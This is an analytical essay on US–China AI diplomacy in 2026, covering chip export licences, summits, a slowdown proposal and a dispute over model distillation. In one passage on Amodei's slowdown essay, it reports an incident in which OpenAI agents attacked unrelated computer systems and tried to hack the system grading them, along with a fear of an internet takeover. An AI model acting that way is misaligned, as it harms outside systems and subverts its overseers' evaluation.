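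The first deliveries followed in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. By then the United States allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland to protect demand for domestic ones. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the chips had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese suppliers were already taking over the market.

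Nvidia's accounts show the same slow start. In the quarter that ended on 26 July, H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The company also took a $400 million charge related to the H200 in the first half of its financial year. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If the 25% tariff applied to the full amount, the US government collected about $600 million.

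On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included no more sales. She did not say why or for how long.

H200s were meanwhile being stored in Hong Kong, which has its own customs system, while awaiting Beijing's approval for large-scale imports. Two unnamed sources put the number at about 600,000, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, but the $2.4 billion in those accounts would come to only $4,000 per chip. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

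Three days after Kress's announcement, Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200 while China tried to develop its own chips. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind in that effort, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies wanted the chips, although the remark could be read to mean they did not. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost mainland buyers more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. Orders for the H200 were scarce mainly because the Chinese government restricted them.

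### What access was worth to Beijing

Only the Chinese government could agree to a national limit on AI or admit inspectors, so chip access gave Washington leverage only to the extent that the government, and not just Chinese companies, wanted the chips. Beijing had to weigh better models now against a weaker domestic chip industry later.

This can make a valuable product useless for bargaining, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a batch of H200s would bring Beijing 30 units of benefit by improving Chinese AI, but 20 units of harm because domestic chipmakers would lose orders and experience. The net benefit would be 10, so Beijing would refuse any safety limit that did it more harm than that. If Chinese companies could get half the improvement in other ways, the batch's benefit would fall to 15, less than the harm, and Beijing would turn it down even if Washington asked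 for nothing in return.

Chinese companies had other ways to get computing power, each of which reduced the value of an American licence. They could buy weaker chips that needed no special permission, rent better ones in foreign data centres or use smuggled machines. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said his company had obeyed the rules (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

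Beijing's refusals are hard to reconcile with McGuire's report that Chinese officials and companies called American export controls the biggest constraint on their AI. Beijing may have wanted something better than the H200. A one-generation-old chip that Washington might cut off again would not relieve the constraint for long, whereas Blackwell chips or the machines to make advanced chips would do more. Beijing may also have held back because a buyer who seems desperate gets worse terms. The refusals therefore show that it would have conceded little for the H200 on the terms available in 2026. They are weaker evidence of what it would have conceded for Blackwell, which Washington never offered.

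### The dispute over selling

Huang has argued most persistently for selling the chips. In prepared remarks to House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that shutting out American suppliers would give Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, a protected home market in which to grow and set standards. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a world leader. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported. He also has a commercial interest in China's AI market, which he valued at $50 billion in 2025.

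Selling Nvidia chips to China could help Washington bargain, because it can only threaten to cut off a supply that China already relies on. AI developers write their software for a particular kind of chip, and switching to another takes time and money. If most Chinese developers relied on Nvidia, losing access to the next generation would hurt them, and Washington could offer to keep selling the chips in return for safety measures.

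But dependence can give leverage only if the buyer lets it develop, and the Chinese government had reasons not to. The H20 ban of April 2025 had shown that the US could cut off Nvidia's chips, and Lutnick then announced that dependence was the aim. Beijing's rationing in 2026 was a sensible response to that risk. The government let in some H200s for training, for which Chinese chips were weakest, and tried to have domestic suppliers provide the chips for running models. China could therefore get some of the benefit of American chips without giving Nvidia the market that Huang hoped to keep.

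It is also unclear whether sales would slow China's efforts to replace American chips. Huang said that restrictions had strengthened Nvidia's Chinese competitors, which is plausible because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia must buy elsewhere. But Beijing kept promoting domestic chips after Washington cleared the H20 and the H200, partly by blocking imports of those two chips. A supporter of sales could reply that the offers came too late, after three years of controls had convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers. If so, selling older chips in 2026 was unlikely to restore the dependence the strategy required.

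One argument against selling chips to China is that the sales may erode the lead the United States hopes to bargain with. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wrote in May that access to the H200 "threatens our lead in the AI race". Amodei repeated in a July policy statement that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment.

The quantities on offer were large enough to matter. If ten companies had each bought 75,000 H200s, together they would have had 15 times as many chips as the roughly 50,000 that DeepSeek had reportedly gathered by early 2025, and as much computing speed as about 5 million H20s. A company with 75,000 H200s could have trained a much better model than it could have on H20s. Supporters of the sales could answer that American companies would still have had Blackwell chips and, because of the cap, at least twice as many Nvidia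 chips as China received under licence, but those conditions would only slow China's progress relative to the United States.

China bought so few chips that the sales probably reduced the US lead only slightly. Opponents of the sales deserve little credit for this, because the Chinese government did more than Congress to limit the damage.

A permanent ban on advanced chip sales, like the ban Amodei favoured, would leave Beijing nothing to gain by negotiating. When Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" and the key thrown away. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of endangering national security for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

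Chips can serve as an inducement only if Washington is willing to sell them in return for a concession and to refuse them without one. Washington could reduce the risk of selling by releasing a small batch each time inspectors verified a step. The administration instead made the chips available to approved companies that paid, and many of its critics opposed selling them on any terms, so a supporter of trading chips for safety concessions would have had to disagree with both.

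### The November 2026 rule on remote use

The Commerce Department's rule of 15 November 2026 was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they could not import. It took effect four days later, on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in American chip controls. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and a B200 scores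 about 36,000. The threshold equals roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s, far fewer than developers use to train leading models.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because the rule counts data centres that share resources as a single system. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempts companies based in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

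The administration presented all this as denial. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, and did not mention negotiations with China or anything Beijing could do to have the rule relaxed. Bessent made a similar argument the day after the Shenzhen meeting, saying that remote access "has been curtailed" and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

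Domestic politics gave the administration another reason to act. The Commerce Department had faced criticism over its handling of the controls, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help it respond. Morrison Foerster noted that observers expected Congress to scrutinize the administration's record on chip smuggling.

The rule could still become useful in a negotiation, whatever its original purpose. It makes chips harder to rent abroad, which raises the value of any chips Washington agrees to license, and officials can approve or reject each application. China would have more reason to make concessions for access than it had in the spring of 2026, provided Washington said what it wanted in return. But Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and two days after the rule appeared,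 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping any.

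## The Beijing summit and the claim that the lead made talks possible, May 2026

On 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on American television that the United States could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead". This is the clearest official statement of the entente strategy's premise that a rival who is behind will negotiate. The visit produced an agreement to start a government dialogue on AI, but most of the evidence suggests that the US lead was not the main reason for it.

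### What Bessent said

In CNBC's (2026) transcript of the interview, recorded in Beijing, Bessent called the United States the "undisputed leader" in AI and said the Chinese were "substantially behind us", though their industry was very advanced. He said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. He did not think "we would be having the same discussions" if China had been as far ahead as the United States was. He also said the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules "and then roll those out to the world".

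Bessent said the American lead was the reason "we are able to have" the discussions, which could mean that it made Washington willing to talk or that it made Beijing willing. Reuters took it the second way. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the lead "is why Beijing is interested in discussing guardrails", but the transcript contains no such statement. The difference matters because if the lead only made Washington more comfortable about talking, it gave the US no leverage over China.

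Bessent had reasons to reassure Americans. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft, although Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks. Three researchers at Fudan University took Bessent's remark to mean that raising the subject did not show American weakness (*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026).

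Bessent's other answers give little sign that he was using the lead to bargain. Asked who had the stronger bargaining position, he said that a country with a trade deficit always does, and did not mention AI. When asked about reports that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, he said "this is news to me" and referred the question to the Commerce Department. Bessent was leading the AI talks, and if he had not heard about the licences, he is very unlikely to have been offering them in return for safety measures.

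### What the two governments announced

Bessent later called the planned talks on AI protocols one of the visit's three "most important achievements", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The official accounts gave them much less attention. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout of the main session, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), covers trade, Taiwan and several wars but does not mention AI. Neither does its readout of the next day's conversation, *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026). In the *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang listed eight fields in which the two countries would expand exchanges, including tourism and agriculture but not AI.

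At *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*, a Japanese broadcaster asked whether the presidents' talks had produced anything on AI. Guo replied that all parties should promote AI's "open and inclusive development". The White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

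Trump told reporters on the flight home on 15 May that "we talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star. When they asked which ones, he replied vaguely that they were "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". He also told Fox News that day that the United States was leading "by a lot", but that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

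This fits badly with Bessent's account. Trump was as sure of the lead as Bessent was, but he expected to win the race, so he doubted that the two countries would limit it. Trump also told Fox that American progress had "very surprised" Xi. If that is true, the lead would pass the first of the five tests, which is that both sides recognised it. No Chinese account confirms this.

China officially confirmed the dialogue on 19 May. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, the presidents had "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Guo did not mention a protocol, guardrails or non-state actors.

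Some press reports went further, including MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026), which said the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails for the most powerful models. No official text from the summit supports this, and the confirmed result was a promise to hold talks. The Next Web found no signed text, schedule or working group, and neither government published the protocol that Bessent had described.

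### Which government had changed its mind

Beijing had already agreed to talks twice under Biden, and the Trump administration let them lapse. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Sullivan recalled the administration's lack of interest and added, "That's all changed in the past few weeks." This history weighs against the claim that the American lead made China willing to talk, which implies that China had been the reluctant side.

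In the weeks before the summit, the Americans also seemed keener on talks in public. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the two governments were planning regular meetings on unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Bessent was leading for the United States, and China had so far involved Liao Min, a vice finance minister. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry said it had "no information available at this time" when a reporter asked about the plan on 7 May. Three days later, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, an American official said the United States wanted to "open up a conversation" and see whether to establish a channel.

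Beijing may have been hiding its interest in talks to get better terms. But there is no sign that it had been refusing to talk, so its agreement in May was not a concession that the US needed leverage to win.

The size of the lead does not explain the timing either. The lead was largest during the Geneva talks of May 2024, which achieved little, and had shrunk by the Beijing summit. The talks stopped between the two meetings even though the United States stayed ahead. PolitiFact recorded Trump saying in several appearances in January 2026 that the country was leading China by a lot, but his administration was not yet seeking talks.

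The US led in AI throughout, so its lead cannot explain why talks resumed in May. The lead could still have been necessary for the talks, as Bessent implied when he spoke about the situation if China were ahead. Nobody can check that, because the two governments have never discussed AI with China in the lead.

### Alarm over Mythos

The best models had become better at hacking shortly before the summit. On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries and included no Chinese institutions. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions with Beijing about an emergency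 channel.

The alarm explains Washington's change of mind well. Bessent, who was preparing to talk to China, was also worried about the banks. He told CNBC that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to find and patch vulnerabilities, and would extend the work to smaller ones.

Mythos was an American model, but a Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary published just before the summit gave the likely reason it made Washington want to talk to Beijing. Chinese models would probably soon have comparable abilities, and criminals could misuse a model wherever its developer was. By this argument, the United States needed the talks because its lead was short. With a secure lead of several years, it could have kept such models out of criminals' hands for a long time without China's help.

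Alarm in Beijing further supports Bessent's claim. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials had first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting China's access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyber tools and deny them to China, leaving its telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* summarises a Bloomberg report that officials in Beijing saw such models as potential offensive weapons by August.

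This fear was partly about being behind, and Mythos may have been the first model to make the American lead feel dangerous in Beijing. In that sense, the Mythos explanation overlaps with Bessent's. But China's response gives his explanation less support. China agreed to a dialogue, as it had before Mythos existed, and a frightened government may also hurry to build its own version.

### Other reasons to talk

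The two countries also shared an interest in stopping terrorists and criminals from using powerful models. McGuire, who doubted that China would negotiate in good faith, accepted that an AI-designed biological weapon could be catastrophic for both. The Fudan researchers thought Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors shifted the subject from the two governments' rivalry to a threat both could agree they shared. If each country would want the same safeguards anyway, neither needs leverage to get the other to discuss them.

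The common interest weakens once the safeguards require sacrifices. MacCarthy and Schonander pointed out that almost all Chinese models are open-source, which Chinese developers use to spread them widely at home and abroad. Anyone can download such a model and remove its protections. A serious protocol for keeping dangerous models from non-state actors would therefore have to restrict some open releases, which would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. The United States would have had difficulty asking for this, since it had no such restriction itself and its AI Action Plan had encouraged open models. Getting China to accept such a restriction would be a real test of US leverage, but there is no sign that Washington tried in Beijing.

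The general improvement in relations made talks easier. Trump's visit was the first by an American president in nearly nine years, and the two governments agreed to build a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". When Fox asked Trump for the most significant specific result, he said "the most important thing is relationship", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *Bret Baier Interviews Donald Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026). A new dialogue on AI fit this emphasis on better relations and committed neither side to much. But relations had been improving since the truce reached in Busan in October 2025, and the Busan meeting had produced no AI dialogue. Better relations probably helped the talks resume without determining when they did.

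China also wanted recognition as an equal. Guo described the two countries as "two leading AI powers", and Bessent had called them "the two AI superpowers". The Fudan researchers read the American position as the first public acknowledgement that China was a peer competitor. They also disputed how much the American lead was worth, noting that China was ahead in patents, publications and robotics. They acknowledged, however, that US private investment in AI was about 23 times China's. If Beijing valued the recognition, Washington gave it something by holding the meeting.

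Beijing had reason to play down an exclusive arrangement with Washington, because it wanted to be one of the two leading powers and also to speak for the rest of the world. That may be one reason its summit readouts omitted the subject. On 5 June the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries" and invited others to a July conference on AI governance in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

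The most likely explanation combines several of these causes. Mythos changed Washington's view and made Beijing more worried, the summit gave both governments an occasion to talk, and China had been willing all along. The US lead contributed mainly by making Mythos more frightening to China.

Records of who first proposed the talks, and of what Chinese officials told their leaders about Mythos, could show whether this is right, as could China's later behaviour. If Beijing is talking because it is behind, its interest should fade as its models catch up. By November a Chinese model had reportedly caught up with Mythos Preview in building cyberattacks, and the two governments were still talking. This is only weak evidence against Bessent's claim, since a dialogue is easier to continue than to start. If China mainly fears misuse, it should accept safeguards that bind its own developers without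 asking for chips in exchange. If it mostly wants equal status, it should care more about holding the meetings than about what they decide.

### Access to Mythos

China did want access to American models more advanced than its own. A Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. According to the August report, officials in Beijing questioned why Anthropic was denying China such systems for normal purposes. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst writing in the DigiChina forum, suggested that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of the technology.

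An offer of limited access would have passed the third test because it would have drawn directly on the lead. Washington could have asked China to test its models before release in return, for example. But the risks were serious. China could have used a model meant to help repair flaws in its own networks to find flaws in American ones, and Chinese developers could have trained their models on its outputs. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the subject kept off the agenda and quoted Triolo's own description of it as "politically radioactive".

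In May the decision also belonged to a private company. That changed on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the order for Fable 5 but limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. By the summer the government was deciding who could use the most capable model and could have traded access for a concession, though no official has described such an offer.

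### Two kinds of advice

McGuire, in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, and MacCarthy and Schonander, in work published mainly by the Brookings Institution, gave competing advice on how to use a dialogue.

McGuire saw the lead as a source of bargaining power, but he disagreed with Bessent about whether it was large enough. He thought Beijing worried more about falling further behind than about terrorists using AI, so it would use a dialogue to seek American technology. He advised Trump not to pursue a safety agreement in Beijing, but to hold narrow talks and tighten export controls first. He also opposed loosening the controls in the hope that China would behave well once it caught up.

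His plan depends on China attending talks that exclude what it most wants while Washington increases the pressure. Beijing might stay away, or retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in October 2025. The plan would also take time, and dangerous models would keep spreading while the gap widened. China Books Review's *Before parity* drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lead, arguing that the United States had a narrow window to shape norms and should assume that China would eventually catch up.

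In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), published a week before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander argued that Mythos was the signal to start talks, but that the purpose should be a common understanding rather than a negotiation. In a Brookings article in July, they proposed that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. The subjects would include cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each country would act in parallel for its own reasons, and neither would make its safeguards depend on the other's.

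This could begin immediately and requires little trust. But it can produce only measures that each government already wants, so it could not lead directly to a safety bargain. Even exchanging methods might be difficult, because a good test of whether a model can break into a network contains information about how to break in. Axios reported that both countries were testing the offensive abilities of their best models.

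MacCarthy and Schonander, like McGuire, wanted to keep export controls out of the dialogue, and they ruled out giving China better chips in return for limits on its open-source models. The Fudan researchers, however, called advanced chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in talks on AI. A dialogue on the American terms would therefore exclude the subject by which some Chinese experts meant to judge it.

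Preparations were slow, and by July the two governments had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. Quartz (2026) reported that month that Bessent would lead the American delegation and that the talks should take place before Xi's planned visit to the United States on 24 September. One of Quartz's sources said China wanted technical rather than political talks and was still deciding which ministries would send officials. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, had told reporters before the summit that the presence of Chinese technical experts would show whether the talks were real. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, had heard a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders.

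## The call for a slowdown and the Washington summit, September 2026

Twelve days before Xi was due at the White House, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI that would eventually include China. The heads of two rival companies backed him. President Trump dismissed the idea, and Chinese officials called it fearmongering. The summit ended with a formal dialogue and a plan for an incident channel.

### Amodei's change of mind

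Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of AI companies had already called for tools that could verify a slowdown, in a letter that July. Shortly before the essay appeared on 12 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

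Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

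In January, Amodei had thought a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). In the new essay, he wrote that extra time had become useful because current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight", whereas those of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

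That does not answer his objection from January. He avoided it by asking China for less than a halt and by assigning most of his plan to companies and governments that did not need China's consent.

The plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, work inside it with roughly an employee's access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this was legally difficult and would need government support. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

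Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, agreed that development should slow down.

Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's chief executive was the wrong person to set the pace, because the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. This is a good reason for governments to be the ones who set any limits, but a weaker reason to have no limits.

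### What he asked of China

Amodei described several agreements that Washington and Beijing might reach, from the most feasible to the hardest. The table adds roughly what inspectors would need to check each one.

| Possible agreement | Difficulty, in Amodei's view | What checking it would take |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Most feasible | Tests of whether models will help, and intelligence about state laboratories |
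| Tests for dangerous abilities before release, possibly run by a global standards body | Harder | Access to each country's unreleased models |
| A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself | Hardest | Access to the companies' internal research and records of computing use |

Any of these could have been a safety bargain if both governments had accepted it. In January, Amodei had exempted only biological weapons from his scepticism, so the other two were a change in his position.

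He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would mean giving up little strategic advantage. But when the superpowers agreed to their first limits on missiles, in 1972, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. By agreeing to a limit on AI in 2026, China would have accepted a position behind the United States.

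Amodei wanted to keep China behind the United States in AI. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" and that Washington should go on restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

The US lead was probably four to eight months in May, and Amodei wanted an extra year or two. American companies could not take that much time on their own without falling behind, so by his own reasoning the plan needed either a much longer lead or an agreement with China.

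It is unclear what China would have gained from the agreement. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if Washington was also restricting China's access to computing power. The main benefits would have been equal restraint by American companies and a smaller chance of disaster. Those would matter a lot to a government that feared a disaster or expected to lose the race, but little to one that expected to catch up.

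Amodei called the embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment, but they would help less with an international deal than with a domestic one. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American non-profit's report on an American company, and would probably want its own inspectors. Washington would be very reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic while it was accusing Chinese companies of copying Anthropic's models.

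### Rejection in both capitals

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, saw the essay as an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead", according to Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

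These attacks targeted Amodei's motives and do not show that Beijing thought AI was safe. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on setting up a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

Trump objected for the opposite reason. On 13 September he played down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at an event, and told the audience over the speaker that nothing Amodei had written would "stop our progress". He also called fears that AI could threaten human existence a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage.

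Chinese critics thought a slowdown would protect the American lead, while Trump thought it would give the lead away. Either could be right, depending on what would happen without a slowdown. Suppose the United States leads by 60 points on some scale of AI ability, and the proposed limit would hold both countries to 5 points of progress a month.

| Without a limit | US progress per month | Chinese progress per month | US lead after a year, no limit | US lead after a year, with the limit |
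|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is catching up | 10 | 12 | 36 | 60 |
| US pulls away using self-improving AI | 20 | 12 | 156 | 60 |

The limit would stop China from closing the gap if China was catching up, or stop the United States from widening it if the United States was pulling ahead. A government that was optimistic about its own progress would therefore expect to lose from the limit. In September 2026 both governments had grounds for optimism, since Trump expected to win and several published measures showed China closing the gap.

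If the two governments care only about who is ahead, they will both want such a limit only when both are pessimistic about their own chances. A shared fear of losing control of AI could change this by making a slower race better for each of them, and Amodei tried to spread that fear. Compensating the side that expects to lose from the limit could also change it. For China the obvious compensation was chips, which Amodei ruled out.

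### The quarrel over distillation

On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, opening another dispute about the US lead. The Next Web reported that the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

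Training a model on a stronger model's answers is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. It is also hard to prevent, because customers who buy access to a model receive its answers.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had made a similar defence in talks in July, calling distillation a standard technique (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*). American companies do distil their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of service but which is not in itself illegal.

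Reuters also quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official was right, American companies were partly eroding the US lead through ordinary sales of access to their models. That would weaken US bargaining power, because Beijing could expect to stay close behind whatever happened to its chip supply.

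The July talks are also a rare case in which American officials seem to have objected to a specific Chinese practice in AI and Chinese officials refused to give way. Stopping the practice would have hurt China, and there is no sign that American officials offered anything in return. The complaint was mainly about protecting the US lead, and stopping the practice would have done little for safety.

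### Talks inside the trade talks

The two governments held their first AI talks since Geneva in the week before the summit. On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said they had held a "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was the first on AI under the trade mechanism. He did not say who had taken part or what they had discussed.

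The setting made it easier than in 2024 to link AI to other issues. Bessent, who had said in May that the American lead made talks on AI possible, was negotiating tariffs and the extension of the truce with the same Chinese delegation, led by He Lifeng, the vice premier responsible for trade. Officials who could settle tariffs or rare earth licences could in principle have traded a concession on either for a commitment on AI.

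There is no sign that they tried. Bessent used the weekend meetings to work on the incident channel, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Many trade issues were also unresolved. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that Bessent said China was buying soybeans as promised but had fallen behind on other farm goods, and that American officials were also complaining about rare earth deliveries. Such shipments are easy to count, so a government that doubted China's word on them would want much better evidence before it relied on a limit on AI research.

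### What the two governments announced

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The American text is from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text is from the State Council, China's cabinet.

| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
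| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
| Limits, tests or inspections | None | None |

Apart from the names, the texts are almost identical, which suggests that the negotiators had agreed on the wording. In May, by contrast, the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry left AI out of their main accounts of that month's summit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The State Council still used "AI", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

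The two sides also promised to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. CBS News saw no major breakthrough in the results, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. China published a list of eight outcomes, according to People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The first was a relationship of "strategic stability". The second was that each leader intended to attend the summit the other would host later that year, with Asia-Pacific leaders meeting in China and the G20 in the United States. Officials in the AI dialogue could therefore report to the presidents at two more meetings within three months.

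None of this required American leverage. China had agreed to a dialogue in 2023 and again in May 2026. Before the summit, the technology analyst Paul Triolo told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety".

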